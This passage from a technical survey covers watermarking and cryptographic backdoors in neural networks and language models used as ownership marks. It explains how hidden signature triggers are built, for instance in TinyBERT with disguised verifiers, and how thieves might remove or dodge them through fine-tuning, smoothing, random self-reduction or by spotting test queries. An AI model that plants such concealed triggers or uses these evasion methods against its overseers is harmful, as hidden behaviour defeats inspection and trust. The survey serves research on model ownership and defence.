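- With noise of twice ε, the quality score reached zero at ε = 1, and the test still recognised at least half of the responses.
- With noise of five times ε, quality was close to zero for ε of at least 0.6, and detection failed because most responses repeated the same few tokens.

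According to the paper's summary, the strongest attack had to reduce quality to 0 out of 100 to bring detection down to 50 percent. That result is for the middle case at ε = 1, the strongest mark the paper discusses. It is evidence that the mark resists a thief who adds noise blindly, as the theorem assumes, but the paper tested no attack that used training.

The proof guarantees little about detection in texts this short. It bounds the chance of missing a marked text at roughly e^(−ε⁴T), where T is the number of different tokens. At ε = 0.3, the bound is meaningful only above about 125 different tokens, and most of the responses had fewer than 100. The evidence for how well detection works on these responses therefore comes mainly from the measured rates.

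### A mark without a trigger

Christ and colleagues' watermark slightly changes every answer and, unlike a backdoor, needs no special input. An owner can test an article found online without knowing the prompt or having access to the service that produced it. The owner can also test a thief's server with ordinary questions, so the thief cannot recognise or block the test.

The mark may also survive model extraction, which completely removes a signature backdoor. The model's text contains the mark, and Christ and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on text with other watermarks learned to produce those watermarks. They did not test this with their own watermark.

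In exchange, the owner gives up secrecy, and Christ and colleagues do not claim that their mark is undetectable. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) object that the mark favours the same tokens in every context, so an attacker who studies enough of the model's text can work out which ones. Such an attacker would know far more about Δ than the theorem assumes.

A match shows only that a text probably came from the marked model or a descendant of it, and anyone may use an openly released model to produce such text. To prove ownership of the model, the developer would still need a dated commitment to the key, as with a trigger set.

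### What happens after release

People who download an open model often change it for reasons unrelated to theft. Gloaguen and colleagues call a mark durable if it survives such changes. They used several methods to mark the language model Llama-2-7B, altered it, and had it write 100 passages of 200 tokens. The table shows the percentage of passages recognised as marked when the threshold wrongly flags 5 percent of unmarked text.

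| Change to the model | Christ and colleagues | GaussMark | Distilled green list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Deleting half of the weights | not tested | 97 | 100 |
| Even merge with the unmarked model | 93 | 68 | 50 |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 24 | 48 | 35 |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 23 | 29 | 22 |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 51 | 66 | 55 |

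GaussMark (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) adds random noise to one of the network's existing weight matrices. The distilled green-list mark comes from training one model to imitate another whose sampling rule favours a secret, changing set of "green" tokens.

Quantization (rounding the weights) and pruning do little harm, because both are designed to keep the model's behaviour the same, which also preserves the mark. Merging averages the weights of two models. An even merge with the unmarked original shrinks the random biases of Christ and colleagues to about 71 percent of their size, which leaves most of the signal. Fine-tuning on ordinary text does the most damage because it trains the model to imitate unmarked text.

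The text theorem considers only changes to the biases of the last layer, where the mark of Christ and colleagues sits, so it does not cover fine-tuning that counteracts the mark by changing the rest of the model. LoRA did this in these experiments. It trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, including those biases. Detection fell to 94 percent after 500 steps on web text and to 62 percent after 2,500. The mark was still intact, and an owner who obtained the weights could have found it with the inner product.

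Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that no existing mark is truly durable, which is right for their purpose of recognising individual texts. An owner who wants to identify a model has an easier task because they can collect many texts from the same service. If 23 percent of passages pass the test instead of 5 percent, 100 independent passages should give about 23 matches instead of 5, a difference of eight standard deviations. The owner would first have to confirm that text from similar unmarked models passes only 5 percent of the time.

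### Marks trained to last

Later researchers have tried to build durability into the marking process. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) simulate merges while training a green-list mark. At every training step, they mix the current weights with the unmarked model's in a random proportion and adjust the marked model so that the mixture writes marked text. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised detection after merging by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51, at a threshold that 1 percent of unmarked text also passes. When they merged two fine-tuned copies of the marked model, the mark was often stronger in the merged model than in either copy.

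Fine-tuning still reduced detection from about 98 percent to between 15 and 25 percent on the subject of the fine-tuning, such as mathematics or German, and to between 28 and 40 percent on other subjects. Detection therefore falls most on the texts that a specialised copy is most likely to produce.

Xue and colleagues found that fine-tuning erases a mark when the training text contains many of the tokens that the mark disfavours, and preserves it when the training text is itself marked. They therefore generate text with the mark's token preferences reversed, use it to estimate the change in weights that would best erase the mark, and train the model to withstand that change. At a 5 percent threshold, their method recognised 70 percent of texts after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37 percent after 1,500, while the best earlier methods recognised 48 and 23 percent.

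OpenStamp, from Bakshi and colleagues, puts the mark into the unembedding matrix, the main table of weights in the last layer. Every language model has this matrix, and a thief cannot simply switch the layer off. The added weights sort contexts by meaning and give each group its own list of favoured tokens, so a paraphrase tends to keep the same list. The owner tests a text by comparing its probability under the marked and original models. The following percentages are for Llama-2-7B at a 1 percent threshold.

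| Condition | OpenStamp | Christ and colleagues | GaussMark | Distilled green list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model paraphrases the text | 90.7 | 72.4 | 55.0 | 60.2 |
| Instruction tuning, tested on news text | 100 | 96.5 | 77.5 | 95.2 |
| Instruction tuning, tested on answers to instructions | 69.9 | 70.7 | 30.1 | 9.0 |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 100 | 99.4 | 85.4 | 97.6 |

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that turns a model that only continues text into one that follows requests. It weakened the marks most on the kind of text it taught, as in the experiments of Scharff and colleagues. Longer fine-tuning on web text weakened every mark, though OpenStamp's lasted best.

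Bakshi and colleagues also tried replacing the whole unembedding matrix with random numbers and retraining it. After 800 million tokens of training, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. The attack leaves the model much worse, but it is also crude, since the thief throws away everything the layer had learned.

The newest of these marks, *SAME* (2026), ties the owner's signal to private representations of meaning. The paper reports that the mark resists various removal methods, and it too says that earlier marks do not persist when users adapt an open model.

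OpenStamp has no counterpart to the theorem of Christ and colleagues, and its score is not a formal statistical test, so the owner cannot calculate the chance of a false match in advance. The method also requires the original unembedding matrix to stay secret, and many developers have already published theirs. Anyone who has the original can subtract it from the marked matrix to recover the mark, so Bakshi and colleagues rule out using the method on models whose unmarked weights are public.

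## Removing a backdoor without finding it (2022 to 2024)

A thief who cannot find a watermark in a stolen network's weights can leave them unchanged and put a wrapper around the network. The wrapper is a short program that receives each query, sends altered versions of it to the network and combines the answers. Researchers designed such wrappers to protect clients from dishonest trainers, but a wrapper that disables every backdoor also disables an owner's watermark.

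### Averaging over noisy copies

Goldwasser and colleagues end their 2022 paper with a wrapper of this kind. Given an input x, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, runs the network h on the noisy copy, repeats this many times and averages the outputs. The result approximates h̃, the average of h's outputs over all possible noise. A signature hidden in the fine detail of x is invalid in almost every noisy copy, so it has almost no effect on the average.

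Their Theorem 7.1 covers networks whose output lies between −1 and 1. It assumes that the true function f* changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the inputs have a uniform distribution over some region of d-dimensional space with finite volume. Then:

- for any two inputs x and y, |h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖;
- the average error of h̃ is at most the average error of h plus 2Lσ√d.

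The first bound limits the effect of any trigger of a given length and assumes nothing about the network or the true function. The published proof omits a cross term when expanding a squared distance, but the bound is still true, and directly comparing two overlapping normal distributions improves the constant from about 3.8 to 0.8. The second bound depends on L because averaging blurs the network's answers, which does little harm if the true answers change slowly. A thief who doubts the assumptions can measure the wrapped network's accuracy on test data.

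In the paper's example, the network has error ε, L is d^(−3/4), and the thief sets σ to εd^(1/4). The added error is then 2 · d^(−3/4) · εd^(1/4) · d^(1/2) = 2ε, so the total error may triple to 3ε. In return, no change to the input shorter than εd^(1/4)/(4√2e) can move the output by more than 1/4. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that a trigger for binary inputs would have to flip at least on the order of √d bits.

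The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With a million coordinates and an error of 0.05, σ is about 1.6 and the error may rise to 0.15. The published bound then covers triggers of length up to 0.1, or 0.5 with the better constant. The cosine key with 100 entries has length 20, so neither version covers it.

The wrapper also increases the computation needed for each answer. By the paper's estimate, a thief must run the network about 106,000 times per query to get within 0.01 of the true average with 99 percent confidence. A tolerance of 0.1 reduces this to about 1,060 runs.

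### Longer and sturdier triggers

An owner who expects noise of size σ can use triggers much larger than σ. Goldwasser and colleagues add that error-correcting codes, which store information redundantly, can make the signature backdoor withstand noise that is small compared with the trigger.

Suppose the noise flips the sign of each coordinate with probability 10 percent. A 512-bit signature written in those signs survives intact with probability 0.9⁵¹², which is less than 10⁻²³. If the owner writes each bit into 15 coordinates and the network takes a majority vote, all 512 bits survive about 98 percent of the time. The trigger then occupies 7,680 coordinates, more than twice as many as a CIFAR-10 image has.

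The owner must also protect the signed message, because the original signature covers the signs of all the other coordinates and noise will flip some of them. One solution is to sign a short serial number instead and hide it next to the signature with the same redundancy. But then the signature no longer depends on the rest of the input, so a thief who sees one triggered input can copy the trigger into another.

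Smoothing cannot remove the cosine backdoor at any noise level. Adding the key reverses the network's answer at practically every input, including the noisy copies, so it also reverses their average: h̃(x + key) ≈ −h̃(x). This is compatible with the first bound because h̃ is close to zero everywhere once σ is much larger than the key. The smoothed network becomes useless at a much smaller σ, because noise of size σ moves an input by about σ√d, and a cosine network's outputs are almost unrelated for inputs half a unit apart.

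Neither the thief nor the owner wins in general. The thief chooses σ after the owner has fixed the trigger, but does not know the trigger's length and loses accuracy with every increase in σ. The owner does not know σ, but can choose a trigger that only noise strong enough to ruin the model's accuracy would destroy. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues make the same point about any radius that a defender fixes in advance. An owner probably has more freedom than a saboteur in choosing a trigger, because the owner's test picture only has to get an answer from the model.

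*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, describes another way to defeat smoothing. The trainer assigns the wrong label to a chosen input and everything near it. The model then returns the wrong label for every noisy copy, so averaging the results also gives the wrong label. Overall accuracy hardly changes because the neighbourhood is a tiny part of the input space. An owner with a trigger set could try this by training on many noisy versions of each trigger image.

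### Asking the network about random points

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a wrapper that queries the network at random points from the whole input space, rather than near the input x, and works out the answer at x from the results. An accurate network is nearly always right at such random points. Computer scientists call this random self-reduction, and since the 1980s they have used it to correct programs that fail on some inputs.

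Suppose the true answers are a linear function of the input. The wrapper picks two random points on a straight line through x, at distances 8 and 10, and the network returns 5.4 and 6.0. The output rises by 0.3 per unit of distance, so the answer at x should be 5.4 − 8 × 0.3 = 3.0. The network might return 9 at x because of a trigger, but the wrapper never queries it there. The wrapper repeats the procedure with new pairs and takes the median, in case a few of the random points also have corrupted answers.

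Each of the two points must be uniformly distributed over the input region when considered alone, even though both lie on a line with x. Suppose the region is an n-dimensional ball, x is its centre, and the wrapper picks the second point uniformly along the line. Half of these points would land within half a radius of the centre, where a uniformly random point lands with probability only 2⁻ⁿ. An owner could corrupt that inner region without any visible loss of accuracy. The paper therefore derives the correct distribution along the line, which puts nearly all the probability far from the centre.

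Extrapolation magnifies the network's errors because the two points tend to be close together and far from x. If the network had returned 5.41 and 5.99, the answer would have been 3.09, so errors of 0.01 would have become an error of 0.09. In n dimensions the magnification is of order n.

The table gives the paper's main results. "Local" methods produce one clean answer at a time and "global" ones a whole new model.

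| True labels are close to | Kind of method | Labelled examples needed | Growth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n numbers | Local | None | Up to 20n times |
| A linear function plus independent random noise | Local | Some | About n^0.9 times |
| A polynomial of degree d in n numbers | Local | None | Up to (Cnd²)^d times, for a constant C |
| A Fourier-heavy function of n bits | Global | Some | At most a small constant factor |

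For polynomials of degree d, the wrapper uses d + 1 points on the line instead of two. In the linear and polynomial cases without labelled examples, the number of queries does not depend on n, whereas the number of examples needed to learn a linear function from scratch is proportional to n. But for an input with 3,072 numbers, the first row requires the stolen network to be about 61,000 times more precise than the answers the thief wants. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that the required precision must grow at least about as fast as n^(d/4) if a wrapper is to recover a polynomial's true values from queries alone. Their example is two polynomials that differ by less than n^(−d/4) on almost all of a ball but by 1 at its centre.

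The global method uses the fact that any function of n bits, written as +1 and −1, is a sum of products of those bits, each multiplied by a coefficient. For instance, the majority vote of three bits is ½a + ½b + ½c − ½abc. A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold τ if every nonzero coefficient is at least τ in size, so here τ can be ½. An accurate network must have nearly the same coefficients as the true function, even if its trainer hid a backdoor in it. The thief can therefore query the network to find which products occur in the true function, then estimate their coefficients from labelled examples. Any other accurate network would have given the same list, so the new model contains no information about the owner's key.

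Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits are Fourier-heavy. Even for these, the theorem requires the stolen model to be very accurate. For trees of depth 7 on 128 yes-or-no features, the model may be wrong on at most one input in about 590,000.

### What the proofs require of the task

All these results treat the network as a black box and assume nothing about it except that it is accurate, which the thief can check with random test examples. The inputs must also be uniformly distributed, over a bounded convex region for the local methods and over all n-bit strings for the global one. The true labels must have one of the forms in the table. None of these conditions restricts how the network was built, so an owner cannot prevent removal by hiding the backdoor better.

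The standard of success is equally strict, since the cleaned answers must nearly match those of a reference model that does not depend on the stolen one. The basic linear method meets this standard only up to its error margin, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues note that a trainer can fully control where the answer falls within that margin. An owner might be able to hide a mark in these small shifts. The version for random noise removes most of this control by using labelled examples to correct any systematic bias, but a trainer can still influence how widely the answers scatter.

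Blind removal cannot be easy for every task. If the true labels follow no pattern, the thief learns about only one input from each query to the stolen network, and could do as well without the network by using a similar number of labelled examples. At the other extreme, researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can learn every function of log n bits from random examples, yet the global method can efficiently clean a sufficiently accurate model of any such function. This is the worst case for an owner, because the stolen model is valuable and the mark is easy to remove.

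Kaneko calls this approach the natural response when a defender cannot obtain representative examples of the trigger. A thief cannot obtain them until the first ownership test. Smoothing and the local methods leave the original weights on the thief's server, so a judge who obtained those weights could still look for the owner's key. With the global method, the thief can delete the original weights, which would leave the judge nothing to inspect.

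### Recognising a test query

A thief can also leave the watermark in place and refuse to answer the owner's test queries. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a simple check in which the server compares the network's answer to a query with its answers to nearby inputs, and treats disagreement as a sign of a trigger. Like smoothing, the check needs a radius fixed in advance.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse recognition as a game.

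1. The trainer picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. Chance picks the trigger from the same distribution.
3. The trainer picks a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f at the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The server receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must decide which.

A server with unlimited computing time can win almost always if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class's functions can label in every possible combination. Otherwise it cannot. The server labels small batches of random inputs with the suspect function, predicts the answer to the query from each batch, and takes a vote. If the vote differs from the function's answer, the query is probably a trigger. The batches have to be small so that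 most contain no corrupted input. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, the proof gives an error rate of about 1.5 percent.

Cryptographic triggers are extremely rare among ordinary inputs. This hides them from anyone searching for them, but it also helps the thief, because the rest of the function's behaviour contradicts them. The general method takes exponentially long, but Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient version exists for every class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

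Recognition can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A uniformly random input reaches a given leaf 20 checks deep with probability 2⁻²⁰, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in 1,000 needs 20 or more checks. If the backdoor changes the answer for fewer than one input in 2⁴⁰, the trigger must need at least 20 checks in either the original tree or the altered one, and this is unlikely in the original. The server can therefore reject any query that needs 20 or more checks, which takes only one evaluation of the tree.

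Efficient recognition is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In the proof, f is an obfuscated program for a function whose outputs look random. The trainer replaces the function's key with a "punctured" one, which computes every output except the one at the trigger, writes the opposite answer for the trigger into the program and obfuscates the result. No efficient server can then recognise the trigger noticeably better than by guessing. The theorem rules out a method that works for every circuit, but not one that recognises tests in an ordinary trained network, which nobody has obfuscated in this way. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient recognition is possible for circuits of logarithmic depth.

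The trigger in the game is random, which helps the server. If the trainer could choose it, hiding the backdoor would be too easy. Owners do choose their triggers, so the positive results may not apply to them. The random trigger also makes the impossibility result stronger, because that result holds even when the trainer cannot choose the trigger.

### Watermark, defence or transferable attack

In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) ask whether every learning task must favour either the owner or the thief. They find a third possibility and prove that each learnable task has at least one of the following.

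- **A watermark.** The owner trains a model with error at most ε and prepares test queries that look like ordinary data. A thief who holds the model gets more than 2ε of them wrong, whereas someone who trained a model independently can answer them with an error of at most 2ε.
- **An adversarial defence.** The thief can train an accurate model that, for any set of queries, either makes few mistakes or detects that the queries are not ordinary data.
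- **A transferable attack.** Someone can produce ordinary-looking queries that cause too many errors in every model trained with comparable resources.

The proof sets up a game in which one player designs watermarks and the other removes them. If removal succeeds often enough at the game's equilibrium, the thief can defend a model by running the removal strategy on incoming queries and raising an alarm when its answers differ too often from the model's. If removal fails, the queries cause errors in any model the thief can produce. These queries form a watermark if an independently trained model can answer them correctly. Otherwise they form a transferable attack, and the errors are not evidence of theft because innocent models make them too.

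In practice, the theorem guarantees an owner very little. If training takes a circuit of size S, the watermark is guaranteed only against thieves whose circuits are smaller than about √S/log S. Training an ordinary image classifier on ImageNet takes roughly 10¹⁸ operations, so the guarantee applies only to thieves limited to well under 10⁹ operations, and running the classifier on a single picture can take several times 10⁹. The same gap gives defenders a rule of thumb that a computing budget of about T² is enough to build a defence, if one exists, against an attacker with a budget of T.

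Głuch and colleagues also show that the third case can occur, by constructing a task in which half the examples are encrypted in a way that allows computation without decryption. An attacker encrypts inputs close to the boundary between two classes, where models err most, and a defender cannot tell them from other encrypted inputs. This task allows several correct answers per input, so it falls slightly outside the main theorem. They also prove that any task with a transferable attack yields a basic cryptographic object, a pair of distributions that differ greatly but look alike to observers with limited computing power. Such attacks therefore require computationally complex tasks.

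For tasks with a bounded VC dimension, a defence exists that works against attackers with unlimited computing power and needs only polynomial resources. Some of these tasks also have watermarks, but these work only against thieves whose circuits are smaller than a hundredth of the VC dimension. A thief with enough time to train a model can use the defence.

### Photographs and language

Proofs of efficient blind removal cover only regression with nearly linear or polynomial answers and classification by Fourier-heavy rules, all with uniformly distributed inputs. Smoothing is proved to work for slowly changing functions, but only against triggers that are small compared with the noise. These tasks do not include natural images or language. A random point on a line through a photograph usually looks like static, so the network's output there is meaningless, and sentences do not lie on lines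 of other sentences. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues list as open problems finding suitable structure in real data and using the network's weights to clean the network more effectively.

For photographs, the evidence is therefore experimental. Goldwasser and colleagues cite tests by Cohen and colleagues in which smoothing did not reduce the accuracy of several image networks. Choudhary and colleagues have since tried pruning and noise on classifiers with sparse backdoors.

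Later work on generative models combines several models instead of cleaning one. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives an algorithm that either produces an output or abstains, with a risk comparable to that of the safest models in the group. The algorithm works without identifying those models, but their output distributions must overlap. It is based on taking the median of the models' probabilities. If a marked language model gives the word "river" a probability of 44 percent and two others give it 25 and 27 percent, the median is 27 percent, which removes the bias added by the mark.

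Kalai and colleagues tested the method on artificial distributions and image generation, aiming to prevent unsafe outputs rather than remove watermarks. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), considers groups in which safe models outnumber unsafe ones, and excludes the unsafe ones by tracking how often each model's outputs are accepted. A thief with two good unmarked models would have little reason to steal a third. But a thief who had stolen three models from different companies might be able to suppress all three marks, since each mark would be missing from the other two models.

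## Cryptographic backdoors built and tested as ownership marks (2023 to 2025)

Goldwasser and colleagues published their constructions in 2022 without code. Over the next three years, researchers in China, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore and India wrote working versions. Two of these projects were designed to prove ownership, and the others treated the backdoors as a threat. The programs show how much overhead a cryptographic check adds and which inputs have room for a signature. They show much less about whether the backdoors can be removed, because none of the experiments tested the effect of a thief editing the model.

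### A check inside the owner's interface

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking*, consider a different kind of theft, in which a company pays for access to a language model through the owner's interface, builds a chatbot on it and claims to have developed the model. The company never holds the weights, so the owner can put the ownership check in the interface and leave the model unchanged.

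The check uses a message authentication code, a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. Only someone with the key can compute or check the tag. Testing a suspicious chatbot takes four steps.

1. The owner writes a prompt and computes its tag.
2. The owner turns the tag into text, adds it to the end of the prompt and sends the result to the chatbot.
3. The chatbot forwards everything to the owner's interface, which recomputes the tag from the first part of the prompt and compares it with the second.
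4. If they match, the interface returns a statement of ownership, which reaches the owner through the chatbot. If not, it returns the model's normal answer.

Ordinary users practically never send a valid tag, so the model's answers to them stay the same.

Zhao and colleagues chose authentication codes over digital signatures mainly for speed. They measured 0.0114 milliseconds to compute a plain hash. Checking an authentication code took 1.2 times as long, checking a Falcon signature took 5 times as long, and checking an ECDSA signature took 65 times as long. They conclude that signatures are too slow for real services, but even the ECDSA check takes only about 0.74 milliseconds, which is less than a large language model usually takes to produce one token.

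The choice also lets an intruder who reads the interface's code forge triggers, because this check needs the secret key, whereas a signature verifier contains only a public key. Zhao and colleagues accept this because an intruder with that much access could find and remove the check anyway.

Hiding a tag in text is harder than computing it, because a 512-bit tag encoded directly with a 50,000-token vocabulary becomes about 33 tokens of gibberish, which a simple filter can catch. Zhao and colleagues therefore have the language model OPT-1.3B write a readable continuation of the prompt. At each step, a hash of the previous token splits the vocabulary in two, and the next bit of the tag determines which half the model must choose from. For example, a prompt about a girl filling her bird feeders continues with a story about a bird. Each token carries only one bit, so a full tag needs 512 tokens,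 and the method suits only services that accept long prompts.

A reseller could still run a detector for machine-written text and send suspicious prompts to a cheap substitute model. Zhao and colleagues reply that such detectors also flag prompts from many genuine customers, who would then get worse answers. They also propose hiding the statement of ownership in the word choices of a normal-looking answer, because a fixed sentence is easy to filter out.

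The published evidence is the timings and some sample triggers, with no test against a live service. The owner might do just as well with a simpler method, sending the chatbot an unusual sentence and looking for it in the interface's logs. The check is useless if a thief copies the weights, because the thief can run the model without the interface.

### A verifier beside an image classifier

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra use digital signatures and ship the verifier with the model. In their watermarking protocol, an independent auditor runs the test.

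1. The owner takes 100 pictures of handwritten digits, which have nothing to do with the classifier's task, and treats the bytes of each picture as a message.
2. The owner computes a keyed hash of each message, divides it by the number of classes and uses the remainder as the picture's label. With ten classes, a hash of 7,348 would give label 8.
3. The owner signs each message with Dilithium2, a lattice scheme designed to resist quantum computers.
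4. The auditor receives the pictures, labels and signatures, and sends each picture to the suspect model together with its signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the verifier replaces the classifier's answer with the hashed label. Otherwise the classifier's answer stands.

Hashing fixes the labels once the owner has chosen the key and the pictures, so a claimant can't simply pick whatever labels the suspect model already gives.

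The same verifier can also authenticate users and trace leaks. For authentication, the model gives correct answers only to someone with a valid key and scrambles them for everyone else. To trace leaks, the owner gives each customer a copy with its own key. All copies share one set of trigger pictures, but each key produces different labels. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra tested all three uses on the image classifier ResNet-18, simulating 100 customers for the tracing.

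| Percentage of correct answers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pictures, marked model | 92.26 | 80.11 |
| Triggers with valid signatures | 100 | 100 |
| Triggers without valid signatures | 14 | 0 |
| Ordinary test pictures, wrong user key | 9.91 | 0.09 |
| Triggers, labels of the copy's own customer | 100 | 100 |
| Triggers, another customer's labels, average | 10.04 | 0.10 |
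| Triggers, another customer's labels, highest | 23 | 2 |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures is the same with and without the verifier. The 100 percent scores follow from the design, because the program returns the hashed label whenever the signature is valid. The low scores are what guessing would produce. With ten classes, a model should match about 10 of 100 random labels, give or take 3, so 14 is unremarkable, and 23 is about the highest score to expect by chance among the 4,950 possible pairs of customers. The experiment confirms that the code works and that an auditor could easily tell a marked copy from an unmarked one, or one customer's copy from another's.

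The auditor submits the signatures separately from the pictures, but the paper leaves open how this would work on a thief's website, which would normally accept only pictures. The paper is also unclear about how the verifier learns which label to return. If the verifier recomputes the keyed hash, the model must contain the secret key, and a thief with the model's files could read it. If the signed message includes the label, as one passage suggests, the model needs only the public key.

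Leak tracing is also vulnerable to customers who compare their copies. Their classifiers are identical but their keys differ, which shows them exactly where the mark is. The owner also knows every customer's key, and so could make a copy that appears to come from an innocent customer.

### Fitting a signature into a picture

Hiding the signature in the picture itself would make up for the missing input field. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra do this in the sabotage version of their backdoor, where the trigger must look like an ordinary photograph. They write the signature into the lowest bit of the colour values.

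A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so a signature stored in the lowest bit of each value can have up to 3,072 bits. An Ed25519 signature has 512 bits, a sixth of that. A Dilithium2 signature has 2,420 bytes (19,360 bits) and would need more than six of the eight bits in every colour value, which would leave almost nothing of the picture. ImageNet pictures, scaled to 224 × 224 pixels, have 150,528 colour values and can hold either signature in their lowest bits.

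The hidden signatures worked, cutting accuracy on triggered pictures from about 92 to 0.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 80 to 1 percent on ImageNet. But when the experimenters placed the signature even one pixel away from its agreed position, the classifier answered normally. A server that resizes or recompresses uploaded pictures would therefore probably destroy the mark by accident.

Reading the hidden data is also slow. Extracting a Dilithium2 signature and its message from an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18. The relative delay was smaller for larger networks, and parallel processing might reduce it. The watermarking protocol avoids this step because the auditor supplies the signatures separately, so the delay does not apply to the watermark as tested. If an owner hid the signatures in the pictures instead, every query would be delayed, because the model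 would have to check each picture for a signature. The delay could also reveal the backdoor, because the proof of black-box undetectability covers the model's answers but not its response time.

### What the persistence lemma assumes

In January 2025, Ngo and colleagues observed that, for most trigger-set watermarks, the claim of resistance to removal has little theoretical support. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra later offered a proof that their watermark persists through any modification of the classifier. They write the marked model as a pair (C, V), where C is the classifier and V the verifier. Signing a message, verifying the signature and replacing the answer do not involve the classifier's weights, so if a thief turns C into C′, the pair (C′, V) still passes the auditor's test.

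The lemma is true only because it assumes that V stays unchanged. A thief who has the files can delete V, as with the original signature backdoor. The authentication scheme has the same weakness, since a thief can bypass the component that scrambles the answers.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra list the requirement of black-box access among their limitations. They leave white-box security to future work, although the thief in their watermarking scenario steals the model itself. They ran no experiments with fine-tuning, pruning or any other attack. The guarantee would be useful against a thief who runs the stolen package without opening it, or a customer who receives the model in a form that is hard to take apart.

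They also concede that model extraction defeats the watermark. Zhao and colleagues explain that a mark of this kind cannot avoid the problem, because a copy trained on ordinary answers can inherit the mark only if those answers contain it. The marked model would then no longer answer exactly as the unmarked one would. They suggest altering a random share of ordinary answers, which makes the mark learnable but lowers quality somewhat.

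### Signature backdoors in a small language model

At least two attempts to build a cryptographic backdoor alongside a working network came before the one by Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, who believed they were the first. *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Bros, 2024) presents a web page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology where visitors can plant backdoors in networks of up to 64 neurons that sort points on a plane into two classes. In one example, changing a coordinate by less than 0.00000002 flips the label.

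Bajcsy and Bros used a checksum instead of a signature. It adds up the character codes of a number's digits and keeps the remainder after division by 256. Because there are only 256 possible values, ordinary inputs sometimes match the key. In one demonstration, 13 test points matched and their labels changed. The page shows how a trigger works but lacks the security of a real signature.

Van Harskamp used real signatures in a March 2025 thesis, six months before the work of Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra. The backdoored model was a version of TinyBERT, a small language model, set up to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. In the simpler backdoor, the program treats the last 256 characters of the text as an RSA signature of everything before them. If the signature is valid, the last character of the signed text determines the output.

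The RSA check is a separate function that an inspector would notice at once. For a better disguise, van Harskamp built another verifier from the Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar scheme, which consists mostly of the matrix operations that neural networks use. A signature s is a list of 96 numbers, and the hashed message m is a list of 32. The verifier checks whether

sᵀPs = m,

where the public key P consists of 32 tables of 96 × 96 coefficients, about 295,000 in all. For each number in m, the verifier multiplies every pair of numbers in s by a coefficient from one table and adds up the results. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field with 256 elements, so the program looks up each product in a table of 65,536 entries.

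The disguise also needs a hash function that looks like a neural network. Van Harskamp adapted a 2007 design that repeatedly applies a chaotic function to numbers between 0 and 1. He found that some inputs always ended at zero, which would let an attacker create different messages with the same hash. Setting the function's parameter to exactly 1/4 also made inputs end at zero, after about 30 rounds. He excluded these cases but was not sure why the 1/4 setting fails. It probably fails because each round multiplies the number by four and discards the whole part, up to a reflection. This deletes two binary digits per round, and a computer stores only a limited number of them.

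Two messages with the same hash can share a signature, so a weak hash would let a thief copy triggers. Van Harskamp's tests removed the collisions he had found, but they don't show that others are hard to find. The RSA version uses the standard hash function SHA-256 and doesn't have this problem.

The plain model took 0.49 seconds per run, the RSA version 0.46 and the disguised version 3.24. The RSA version's slightly faster time must be measurement noise, since adding a check cannot make a model faster. The disguised hash alone took 2.2 seconds. A user of TinyBERT might well notice the delay, though it would matter less with a larger language model. Both modified versions were as accurate as the plain model on ordinary inputs because the original model still answers them.

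The following table compares how much room the different schemes need in a triggered input.

| Implementation | Scheme | Size in bits | Space in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Authentication code | 512 | About 33 garbled tokens or 512 readable ones |
| Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra | Ed25519 | 512 | Lowest bit of 512 colour values |
| Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra | Dilithium2 | 19,360 | Lowest bit of 19,360 colour values |
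| van Harskamp | RSA | 1,024 | 256 characters |
| van Harskamp | Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar | 768 | 192 characters |

Current standards call for RSA keys of at least 2,048 bits, which would double the RSA trigger to 512 characters. In both of van Harskamp's versions, the signature is a visible string of random-looking characters at the end of the text. An owner could use it to test a thief's service only if nobody filtered out such strings.

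### Random weights on a toy problem

Van Harskamp also implemented the two backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues hide in random weights. Both networks classified points on a plane as inside or outside a circle. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 points that they classified correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Model and input | Cosine network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model, ordinary inputs | 99.36 | 54.62 |
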